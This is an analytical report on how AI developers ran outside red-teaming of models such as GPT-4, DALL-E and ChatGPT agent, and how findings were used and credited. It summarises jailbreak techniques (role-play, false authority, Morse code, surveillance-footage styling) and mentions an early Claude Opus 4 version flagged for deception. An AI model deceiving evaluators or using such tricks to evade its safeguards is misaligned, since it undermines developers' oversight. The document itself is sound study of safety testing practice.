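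### Anthropic's biology exercise

Anthropic took a more structured approach to testing for biological weapons risks in 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. Before testing the model, they worked out what kinds of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine them to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be, since an attacker might need a long series of correct answers rather than one.

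The experts learned how to talk to the model and how to jailbreak it. Anthropic thought that subject experts and language-model specialists would need to work together for at least 100 hours to find out what a model could really do in a single field. OpenAI's experts probably had less time per field. If the 41 testers it named each worked 10 to 40 hours, they averaged 32 to 126 hours for each of the 13 fields.

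Anthropic also gave the experts a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public service, which might have flagged their questions and interrupted their work. Without those tools, Anthropic could learn from the sessions what the model knew, but not whether the company would have caught a real attacker who asked the same questions.

The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, uncommonly in most of the areas the experts studied but more often in others. Anthropic also saw signs that larger models were more capable. It thought the help a model could give an attacker was probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast, and that the risk could become real in two to three years if developers did nothing.

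Anthropic also found that changes in training made the model better at telling harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and that filters made it harder to obtain the several linked pieces of information an attacker would need. It added these protections to its public model. Anthropic published no scores for the model before or after the changes and called the details "highly sensitive", so outsiders cannot verify how well the protections worked.

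A detailed plan like Anthropic's suits a danger that experts already understand, and it was the better approach for biological weapons, where a wrong conclusion could be disastrous. OpenAI's looser campaign was more likely to find unexpected problems, such as the bias Roya Pakzad found in GPT-4's Farsi answers, which a tester could discover with little more than curiosity and knowledge of the right languages.

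### Three measures of time

"Six months of testing" can mean very different things. A campaign's calendar length is the time from start to finish, but the hours each person worked are a better guide to how thoroughly they could test the model. The gap between the last outside test and the launch determines how long the developer has to fix what testers find, and how much the model may change after they leave.

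| Campaign | Calendar length | Hours per person | Gap between last outside test and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworker study | About 7 months | About 12 on average (estimate) | No launch |
| DALL-E 2 | 2 weeks, in one press account | | |
| GPT-4, invited experts | 6 months | 10 to 40 for those Murgia interviewed; about 700 for Labenz, by his own account | |
| GPT-4, ARC | | | |
| Anthropic's biology work | 6 months | More than 150 in total | No single launch |
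| Llama 2 | | | |
| GPT-4V | | | |
| DALL-E 3 | | | |

A small minority of Anthropic's crowdworkers made most of the attacks, so average hours can be misleading. The busiest probably worked around 60 hours each and the rest fewer than three.

The last column has the fewest entries, although it may matter most for safety. We can narrow down the time in two cases. OpenAI had at most about two months between inviting DALL-E 2's testers and opening its preview to trusted users. For GPT-4, the gap varied by tester. Labenz finished around October 2022, which gave OpenAI about five months to deal with his reports. A tester working in February 2023 would have left it only a few weeks.

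A long gap between the last outside test and the release gives the developer time to fix problems, but it also means that the test covers a model the developer has since changed. The best arrangement would be a long period of testing on early versions, followed by a short check of the version the developer intends to release. The check would need to leave time for at least one round of fixes, or the developer would have to either delay the launch or ignore the results.

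### Shorter windows by 2025

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, compared with months previously. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to the Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes the same reduction.

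City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. It quotes a tester saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, with automated tools and tests of near-final models.

The comparison with GPT-4 overstates the cut in testing time for any one person. The whole GPT-4 campaign lasted six months, but a full-time evaluator could do a typical tester's share in a week. Automated tests also let a developer repeat in hours work that once took people much longer, and testing a near-final model is more relevant to the public than testing a version like GPT-4-early.

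Besides reducing the hours of work, a shorter testing period limits who can take part. A professor with classes to teach usually cannot drop everything for a week, so a short window favours firms and full-time specialists over the mixture of people who tested GPT-4. Developers also have less time to fix a problem and ask the person who found it to try again. Automated tests do not replace human testers, because somebody has to discover a danger before anyone can write a test for it.

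Most of these accounts attribute the hurry to competition. A company that waits longer than its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage, and voluntary promises did little to change that. In July 2023, Anthropic and other developers committed at the White House to "internal and external security testing" of their systems, but the wording that Anthropic quotes sets no minimum time. A rule that gave outside testers a fixed number of weeks with a near-final model would disadvantage each company less if it applied to all of them.

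Developers can also make a short test more informative by answering questions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in what METR calls an assurance checklist. METR (2025) reports that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Similar answers could have helped ARC in 2023, when it had to draw conclusions about a model that OpenAI was still changing. METR expects that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work. The approach also depends on truthful answers, which an outsider with a few days of access has little chance to check.

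## How findings were used and credited

Outside testers reported problems, and the developer decided what to do about them. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a testing campaign, OpenAI first sorts the results. Staff check whether the company's policies cover each example and, if so, whether the model broke them. If no policy applies, staff can write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is safe, but describe no way for a tester to appeal.

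### DALL-E 2 and realistic faces

Several testers of DALL-E 2 advised OpenAI to release it without the ability to generate faces, according to Wired. OpenAI instead kept that ability when it opened the preview to trusted users in April 2022, but asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. It explained in May that it was still working on the biases DALL-E had picked up from its training data.

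The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI had blocked users from generating any faces. That is probably a mistake, because people were asked not to share pictures of faces, which would have been unnecessary if they could not make them.

OpenAI believed its request had worked. In May, it reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations. These figures cover only content policy violations that people or software detected, so they are little help in judging stereotypes, which can appear across thousands of images that each look harmless.

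OpenAI then relaxed the limits in stages:

| Date in 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|
| June | Users could share realistic faces of invented people |
| July | OpenAI announced a technique for making pictures of people more diverse, and began inviting a million people from its waiting list |
| September | Users could upload and edit photographs of real people's faces |

In an email to users, quoted in 80 Level's *You Can Now Share Realistic People Generated in DALL-E 2*, OpenAI credited the June change to two new safeguards against deception. One rejected attempts to depict public figures, and the other apparently blocked uploads of human faces. OpenAI announced its work on bias later, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The system would now produce a more varied group of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were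 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. So OpenAI seems to have lifted the limit on sharing before it announced a remedy for bias, the problem it had given as the reason for the limit.

*DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that OpenAI was opening the system to far more people that month. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reported that by September OpenAI was satisfied that it had "new detection and response techniques" to catch misuse of real faces.

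OpenAI had a fair case for rejecting the testers' advice. A ban on faces would have ruled out much ordinary illustration, and OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation over the previous year. The concern about bias was better founded, because by default DALL-E 3 still drew people who were disproportionately white, female and young. OpenAI also had to address images of public figures again, because early versions of DALL-E 3 reliably produced them.

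OpenAI did not mention the testers' advice in its May and July posts. In the July post, it thanked "early users" for flagging biased images but did not mention the red team. Some testers wanted a stricter release, which became public because they talked to a journalist.

### White's chemistry tests

Andrew White warned about what GPT-4 could do when connected to other tools. He told Murgia that he had given the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and had got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The model also found somewhere to have the compound made.

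White was almost certainly the unnamed chemist in OpenAI's system card who used similar tools to find alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI sensibly published the harmless version of the experiment, but did not disclose in the card that a tester had also obtained a suggestion for a nerve agent.

Other testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. But when testers asked for long technical instructions, its answers were often vague or wrong.

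OpenAI dealt with dangerous requests mainly by training the model to refuse them. It collected prompts from users who had consented, from other datasets and from its red-teamers, and had models write more. A separate GPT-4 classifier then followed written rules to grade the model's answers, and could label each one a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical but permitted ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

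In a chemistry example in the GPT-4 system card, GPT-4-early complied with a request to continue instructions for making a dangerous substance at home, and GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure covers every kind of forbidden content and compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much White's reports contributed or how well the fix worked for chemistry.

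Murgia's claim that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear in the released version is too strong. OpenAI concedes in the card that the underlying model's abilities "remain latent" after such training, and it shows jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-4-launch. A month after the release, White said that a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry existed "right now."

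Refusals also only partly addressed the risk White had found in connecting the model to tools. Soon after launching GPT-4, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. Booking a hotel is much less dangerous than ordering chemicals, but the plug-ins expanded the access to tools that had made White's experiment alarming. The testers Murgia interviewed were worried about such connections, and Dan Hendrycks asked what would happen if a chatbot could get into someone's bank account. OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them.

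### Prompts that became automated tests

A developer can keep using a tester's prompt by turning it into a test to run on every new version. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3, whose testers had found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes requests for DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

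GPT-4 wrote the test questions and marked the answers, which is far cheaper than inviting the testers back. But both steps could miss an attack that GPT-4 would neither think of nor recognise.

The testers got little public credit for their prompts. In the 2023 system card, OpenAI named early users and GPT-4 as the two main sources of prompts for its evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues explained a year later, in the white paper, that testers had supplied seeds.

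Red-team material may also have been too easy for some purposes. OpenAI tested its filter for sexual images on several collections, including one labelled "redteam2". On the scale it used, 100 means the filter separates acceptable from unacceptable images perfectly, and 50 is chance. The first version scored 98.4 on the red-team collection but only 63.7 on images from early users. After several improvements, the scores rose to 98.8 and 85.1. OpenAI would have learned very little about the filter's faults from the red-team images alone.

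Only some findings led to a clear fix. DALL-E 3's testers found that asking for the style of grainy security-camera footage could get round refusals or make a fake event more believable. OpenAI reported no specific fix for this, though it said it was developing ways to flag photorealistic images for review. It did stop the system from drawing a fake Missouri birth certificate, which an earlier version had done in an example shown in the system card.

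The GPT-4V system card gives the clearest published example of testers' findings leading to a fix. Testers found that early versions drew unsupported conclusions about people from their photographs. OpenAI had people review examples from the red teaming and trained the model to decline questions such as what personality type someone in a picture has. In later internal tests, the model refused every such request. When doctors found errors in its reading of medical scans, OpenAI instead warned that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function.

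Meta's Llama 2 paper gives a more direct measure of progress, the average number of successful attacks per tester per hour. On the smallest version of the model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Testers may also have run out of ideas, but the figure at least shows whether the same kind of work was getting harder. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for GPT-4's experts.

### Names without findings

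OpenAI thanked its testers by name in all three of its 2023 system cards, including 41 for GPT-4. Each time, it added that taking part "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies. It almost never credited a finding to a particular person, usually writing that "red teamers found" something.

| Model | Outside testers named | Number given | Findings tied to names | Disagreement over the release |
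|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (press reports) | Not by Vox | 23 invited | | Yes, in Wired |
| GPT-4 | 41 | More than 50 | Only ARC's | None from testers |
| Llama 2 | None | 350, including employees | No | None |
| Claude 2 (biology testing) | None | Hours, but not people | No | None |
| GPT-4V | 25 | Only the list of names | No | None |
| DALL-E 3 | 16 | Only the list of names | No | None |

Readers can sometimes work out who found what. For example, two prompts in the GPT-4 system card match the extremist prompts that Paul Röttger described to Sifted. Without that interview, nobody outside the project could have connected them to him.

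In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI credits only one person with finding a specific flaw: Shane Jones, a software engineer who was not among the invited experts on its list of testers. Jones discovered that people could get GPT-4 to produce certain images by writing in Morse code, although it refused the same requests in English. OpenAI thanked Jones as the first person to identify the problem publicly.

Anonymity has some advantages for testers. A specialist in nuclear or chemical weapons may not want the public to know which questions they asked, and someone who studies extremists could become a target. Several people may also have found the same fault. These are good reasons to let testers choose whether to be named, but they hardly justify withholding credit from someone who noticed that GPT-4V's advice on where to live depended on the order in which pictures of state flags appeared.

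### What testers gained and lost

Early access was probably worth more to some testers than their fee. White, for example, got the kind of head start that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, he and several colleagues published a paper on ChemCrow, a system that connects GPT-4 to chemistry tools. ChemCrow closely resembled what OpenAI's card describes, and few other chemists could have started such work before March.

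Other testers later published research that was useful to the public and sometimes unflattering to OpenAI. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika helped write *DecodingTrust*, which assessed how trustworthy the company's GPT models were. Five of the six people who wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature*, including José Hernández-Orallo, had tested GPT-4. The paper found that larger and more heavily trained language models had become less reliable in some ways. These testers had worked on such questions before, so they might well have written both papers without early access.

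Taking part could also lead to further invitations. Ten of the 16 people thanked for testing DALL-E 3 are also on the GPT-4 or GPT-4V list, and Lauren Kahn is on all three. Repeat testers know how the work is done, but inviting them again gives the benefits of early access to the same few people.

In return, testers gave up control over how OpenAI described their work. OpenAI thanked only one GPT-4 tester, Sam Manning, for comments on drafts of the system card. It may have checked particular passages with others, but there is no sign that testers could approve the summary of their findings or add a dissenting note. White could give his own account of the nerve agent only after the launch and through a newspaper.

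### Whether the testing served publicity

Marcelo Rinesi, chief technology officer of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, argued that the DALL-E 2 exercise served to protect OpenAI from liability and damage to its reputation. A company that has consulted experts can point to them if something goes wrong, whether or not it took their advice.

OpenAI mentions its 50-odd experts in the introduction to the GPT-4 system card, but says in the acknowledgements, just before the references, that they did not endorse its plans. Readers who stop early will miss this disclaimer. It is also too general to be of much use, because it applies equally to a tester who was delighted with the release and one who thought it reckless.

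OpenAI has been fairly open about wanting credibility from red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues list greater public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments among its benefits. A company can fairly earn trust through good testing, but outsiders need to know what the testers recommended and how the company responded before they can decide whether it has.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined public accounts of six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six. They followed no common standard for reporting what they had tested or how well their fixes worked, so it was often hard to tell whether they had dealt with a risk adequately. Feffer and colleagues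 conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

The lack of a cancelled release is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that fixes the faults its testers find has less reason to cancel, and six cases chosen from public reports cannot represent the whole industry. Feffer and colleagues also found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their complaint about reporting is more persuasive. They suggest that developers decide how much risk they will accept before testing begins, and state afterwards who must fix each problem and how the fix will be checked. They also point out that employees may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicting interests, while outsiders who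 might recommend it have no power to block it. They therefore want developers to disclose the recommendations they receive. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to publish the advice about faces and its reasons for rejecting it.

OpenAI published more than most developers did at the time. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, said of bias in DALL-E 2 that much of the work was "just being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations", in the article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The GPT-4 card contains a lot of unflattering material, including offensive jokes and tips for evading Twitter's moderators. It also includes some unwelcome outside opinion. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race between AI developers, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would help. OpenAI published this prediction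 in the card on the day it released the model.

That defence answers the charge that the testing was only for show, because testers found real faults, OpenAI fixed many of them, and other developers could learn from the results. But it does not excuse OpenAI's silence about the testers who wanted DALL-E 2 released without faces. OpenAI could have said in one sentence that some testers favoured a stricter release, without giving criminals or competitors anything useful.

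### Named findings in 2025

By 2025, evaluation organisations were getting the kind of credit individual experts had lacked. METR published its own report on GPT-5, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against deploying an early version of the model, internally or externally. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem, and it released a later version.

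Anthropic reported in its card who had objected, to which version and why, and how the company had responded. An organisation like Apollo is better placed to ask for this than a professor hired for 20 hours, because it has its own reputation to protect and can publish its own account. But a developer could report an individual tester's objection in the same way, leaving out the name if the tester preferred.

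## The OpenAI Red Teaming Network and other lasting arrangements

For each of DALL-E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4V and DALL-E 3, OpenAI had to choose the fields of expertise, find suitable people and agree terms with them, though it invited some earlier testers back. Ahmad and colleagues write that this kind of testing takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale.

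OpenAI also sometimes red-teamed new products built on existing models, it said in its 2024 letter to the US standards agency. One example was GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can make. And models change after their release, by which time a group recruited for the launch has usually finished its work.

On 19 September 2023, OpenAI invited experts to join the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023) reported that day. On its web page, OpenAI (2023) contrasted the network with "one-off engagements and selection processes" before major launches.

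### The White House commitments

Two months earlier, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made voluntary commitments at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits them to internal and external red teaming that draws on independent experts. The testing was to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination. The companies also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, join a forum for developing shared standards, and publish the results of adversarial testing.

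Most of the companies already did some red teaming with their own staff. But this was the first time all seven had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*.

The commitments applied only to major public releases of models more powerful than any then available, so a company could release a weaker model without outside testing. They also did not specify who would check that companies complied, as the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023).

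The commitments probably encouraged OpenAI to set up its network, but a company could have complied without a standing pool by recruiting new experts for each release. OpenAI does not mention the commitments on the network's page. In October, however, OpenAI (2023) listed the open call in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, a report on its progress in meeting the commitments.

### The terms of the network

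Anyone could apply until 1 December 2023, and OpenAI selected members as applications came in. It listed 26 fields, twice as many as for GPT-4, and was open to other fields. The new fields included child safety, finance, privacy, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). Nuclear risk, one of the GPT-4 fields, was not on the list, although physics was.

Applicants needed expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI also looked for people from under-represented groups and different parts of the world, and for fluency in more than one language. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI.

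Each member would agree with OpenAI on their hours, and OpenAI said that even five hours a year would be valuable. It would contact members about projects on a new or already released model and pay them for the time they spent. It warned them not to expect to test every model, because it would choose people to suit each project and wanted new perspectives in later campaigns. An NDA covered work for the network. Between campaigns, members could talk to one another about red teaming in general.

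| Term | GPT-4 experts | Red Teaming Network |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Private invitation, though one customer asked to join | Public application |
| Fields | 13 | 26, with others welcome |
| Conflicts of interest | No published rule | None allowed, but no definition given |
| Time | 10 to 40 hours for most of those interviewed | As little as 5 to 10 hours a year |
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | Paid for projects, at an unpublished rate |
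| Confidentiality | NDA, by one tester's account | NDA, with some projects confidential indefinitely |
| Contact among testers | Slack channel during the campaign | Contact between campaigns too |
| Stage of testing | Before release | Any stage, including after release |
| Further work | Some testers invited back | No promise of being called |
| Appeal to someone outside the project | None known | None mentioned |

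The open call was the clearest improvement, because people could now volunteer without already knowing about a secret model. OpenAI also sought people with language skills and from a wider range of countries, which addressed a weakness it had admitted in its group of GPT-4 testers.

Accepting people with no experience of language models brought in more kinds of expert, but risked repeating a problem that Nathan Labenz had seen among the GPT-4 testers, some of whom could not get good results from the model. OpenAI knew that training could help, and told the standards agency in February 2024 that it had trained participants in a study of biological risks to get better performance from GPT-4. OpenAI does not promise members such training on the network's page.

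The rule on conflicts of interest was new but vague. It could have been strict enough to exclude Labenz, one of GPT-4's most persistent testers, because his company was an OpenAI customer, or loose enough to admit academics who stood to gain from early access.

Members were free to publish their own research, but that did not settle whether they could publish what they found on a project. OpenAI did not say which versions of a model they would see, or whether they would test the final one. Members had no stated way to take a concern to anyone above the staff running a project. In its October report, OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of its most powerful models and had reviewed GPT-4. That board would have been an obvious place to send a serious warning, but OpenAI did not mention it on the network's page.

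Because OpenAI never promised members any work, it could also stop using a critic without removing them from the network. Labenz learned that he was out, but a network member who heard nothing for a year could not tell whether OpenAI was displeased, had no suitable project or wanted someone new. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped anyone this way, but the terms would have made it hard to detect.

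### The public event at DEF CON

The largest public test of 2023, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in August, was organised very differently. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, including a group of 220 community college students and others from organisations that rarely have a say in new technology. Each had 50 minutes on a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to invent a place. Judges awarded points, and the top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

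In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that a few companies were interested in the event in late 2022, but all of them lost interest after ChatGPT came out and people were posting its failures online every day. The organisers had given up by the end of January 2023, but they revived the plan after a trial with college students in March and support from the White House science office. They hid which company had made each model and agreed to wait six months before disclosing flaws.

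The organisers also dropped image generators because they thought disturbing pictures would affect people more than text would. They had a therapist on call, but nobody asked to see the therapist.

They had planned to publish a report in February 2024, but it came out in early April, judging by the date of *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), an article about its findings. According to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, as did speaking with false authority. People do these things in ordinary conversation, so an innocent user could mislead a model by accident. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy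 to lead into factual errors.

The organisers released the conversations along with the report, so outside researchers could check the conclusions, which nobody could do for GPT-4. But they did not label the conversations by company. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Readers could learn how language models failed in general, but not which developer's models had the most problems. Two of the companies, Cohere and Google, had staff among the report's authors, and all the partners saw it before publication, though the authors say they did their analysis independently.

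The DEF CON event suited simple faults that many people can recognise. Grading was still difficult, and at a trial at Howard University in July, the organiser could not judge several entries because he lacked the cultural background. An expert in OpenAI's network might have only five hours a year, but that was six times as long as a DEF CON session, and OpenAI could match the expert to the subject.

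In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House called the event a prototype and hoped it would help make outside testing continuous. The organisers held another in 2024. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), it focused less on finding trick prompts for several models and more on how to report flaws in a single model.

### Bounties, shared definitions and other companies

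Bug bounties were already a standing arrangement, since anyone could report a flaw at any time. Under the White House commitments, companies were to extend them to unsafe behaviour by AI systems or offer contests and prizes instead. OpenAI cited its existing security bounty in its October report, although that programme paid for very little of what red-teamers looked for. OpenAI did not announce a general bounty for safety problems until March 2026.

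The Frontier Model Forum worked on a shared vocabulary and defined red teaming as structured probing. OpenAI, a member, used the definition almost word for word in its letter to the standards agency. The definition does not cover pay, hours, secrecy or which version of a model testers should see. It is broad enough to fit all the case studies the Forum published with it, which range from work by invited experts to one language model attacking another.

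OpenAI reported in October 2023 that it had started a working group at the Forum to let developers warn one another confidentially about dangerous abilities, including those found by red-teamers. An outside tester's discovery at one company might then help protect users of another company's model, though the tester would depend on the first company to pass it on.

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have had a standing pool like OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic's published case study describes experts working on one subject, and Meta assembled its large mixed group for Llama 2. Google and Microsoft described their own red teams that year, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Any of these companies may have kept a private list of people to call, but none is known to have advertised for members and published its terms as OpenAI did.

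### What became of the network

OpenAI told applicants it aimed to give them an answer by the end of 2023. It does not seem to have published a list of members, or how many people applied or got in. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) called the network "extensive" and said it included individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations.

Some later system cards mention the network. For o1, a model released in December 2024 that reasons step by step before answering, OpenAI asked members to hold conversations in which o1 and the older GPT-4o replied side by side. Members rated the conversations without knowing which model was which. This was a better way to compare models than asking for impressions, as OpenAI had largely done with GPT-4, because testers' expectations of the new model could not influence their ratings.

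OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the network's work. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and OpenAI was concerned that it might help someone make a biological weapon. The company chose 16 members of the network, all with relevant doctorates and experience of OpenAI's earlier biosafety tests, and gave them a version of the agent that had its safety training and early forms of its filters.

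The members sent in 179 reports. Of these, 110 described conversations they considered unsafe, and some of the others described cases where the model had been too cautious. OpenAI found that 16 reports exceeded its threshold for biological risk. It either fixed the problem or, after reviewing the conversation, decided that its rules allowed the answer. It also used the testers' hardest prompts to measure how well the model's training worked. Without the filters, the model answered about 88% of them safely, compared with 78% for an earlier model, o4-mini.

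OpenAI used the same testers to check whether it would catch a real attacker, which tests before release often don't show. It ran two days of their conversations through its normal system for detecting abuse, and its staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been testing.

This campaign shows the main advantage of a standing pool. Few people have both a doctorate in the subject and practice at attacking language models, but OpenAI could call on 16 such specialists who already knew its safeguards. A vetted list is also more useful now that testing periods can be very short, because finding and checking new people takes time. But people who know the safeguards well may keep trying the same kinds of attack. OpenAI's stated aim of bringing new perspectives to each campaign conflicts with its preference for experience, and for biological weapons it was probably right to choose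 experience.

OpenAI could balance the two by admitting new members regularly. After the first round closed, OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023) said applications might reopen "in the near future". In November 2026, the page still gave 1 December 2023 as the closing date, and there is no sign of a second public round. The company may have added people privately, but selection would then depend again on whom the staff already knew, which was the weakness of the GPT-4 group. OpenAI had told the standards agency that the best mix of testers would change as models gained new abilities.

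It is unclear whether the network still operates under its old name. OpenAI described its outside testing in November 2025 and referred to "structured red teaming efforts", but did not mention the network. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered places to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" as well as to new applicants. Some people on that list may have been network members. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Biology specialists can still have a lasting arrangement with the company, but the bounty pays them for breaking the safeguards, while the network paid them for their time.

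### Evaluation organisations and government institutes

In August 2023, CyberScoop reported that no industry existed to test AI models on a large scale. Two years later, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, asked AI companies about their testing, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British government institutes (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). It said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. This was an advance on GPT-4, whose final version the Alignment Research Center did not get to test before release.

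OpenAI now distinguishes this work from red teaming, which it describes as attacking particular safeguards. Some organisations run their own tests of a model's abilities, sometimes with its safeguards removed or with access to its written reasoning. Others review OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the experiment. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. OpenAI never published a similar response to the testers who wanted DALL-E 2 released without the ability to generate faces.

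OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts with these organisations. The organisations may publish their work for non-commercial purposes, but they need OpenAI's written approval first. A model's output counts as confidential if that version is not publicly available when the organisation wants to publish, so a test of an early version could remain secret even after the finished model came out. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, a much clearer limit than "an indefinite period". Another excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential. If red-teamers signed something similar, that would help to explain why their contracts have not become public.

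OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Those aims are reasonable, and METR and Apollo Research have published reports after such reviews. But a company that can withhold approval can also delay or prevent an embarrassing report, and the excerpts do not mention any independent person who could settle a dispute. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on how outside evaluations should work. OpenAI has plenty of relevant experience, but it also has an interest in how demanding the standards become.

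Government institutes don't need developers to pay them. For ChatGPT agent, Britain's AI Security Institute saw OpenAI's safety rules and the reasoning of its automated monitors, which an ordinary attacker could not see. Over four rounds, starting with tests of o3, it found seven attacks that worked for a wide range of forbidden requests and that OpenAI could reproduce on early versions of the agent. OpenAI fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. The institute's better access and repeated rounds probably helped it find more, but we can't be sure because the two groups ran different tests.

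The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency, also tested the agent. OpenAI gave its staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released product to look for security flaws. OpenAI kept some control even when the testers were from government. It provided the biology questions for the tests before release, and both institutes depended on it for access.

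### Outside auditors

When OpenAI launched its network in 2023, it described the work as a complement to outside governance such as third-party audits. An auditor could check whether a company did the testing it promised, dealt with the results and followed its own rules for release, perhaps without ever attacking a model. An outsider would then judge whether the developer had done enough about its testers' findings, though the value of that judgment would depend heavily on what the auditors could see and whether they could publish their conclusions.
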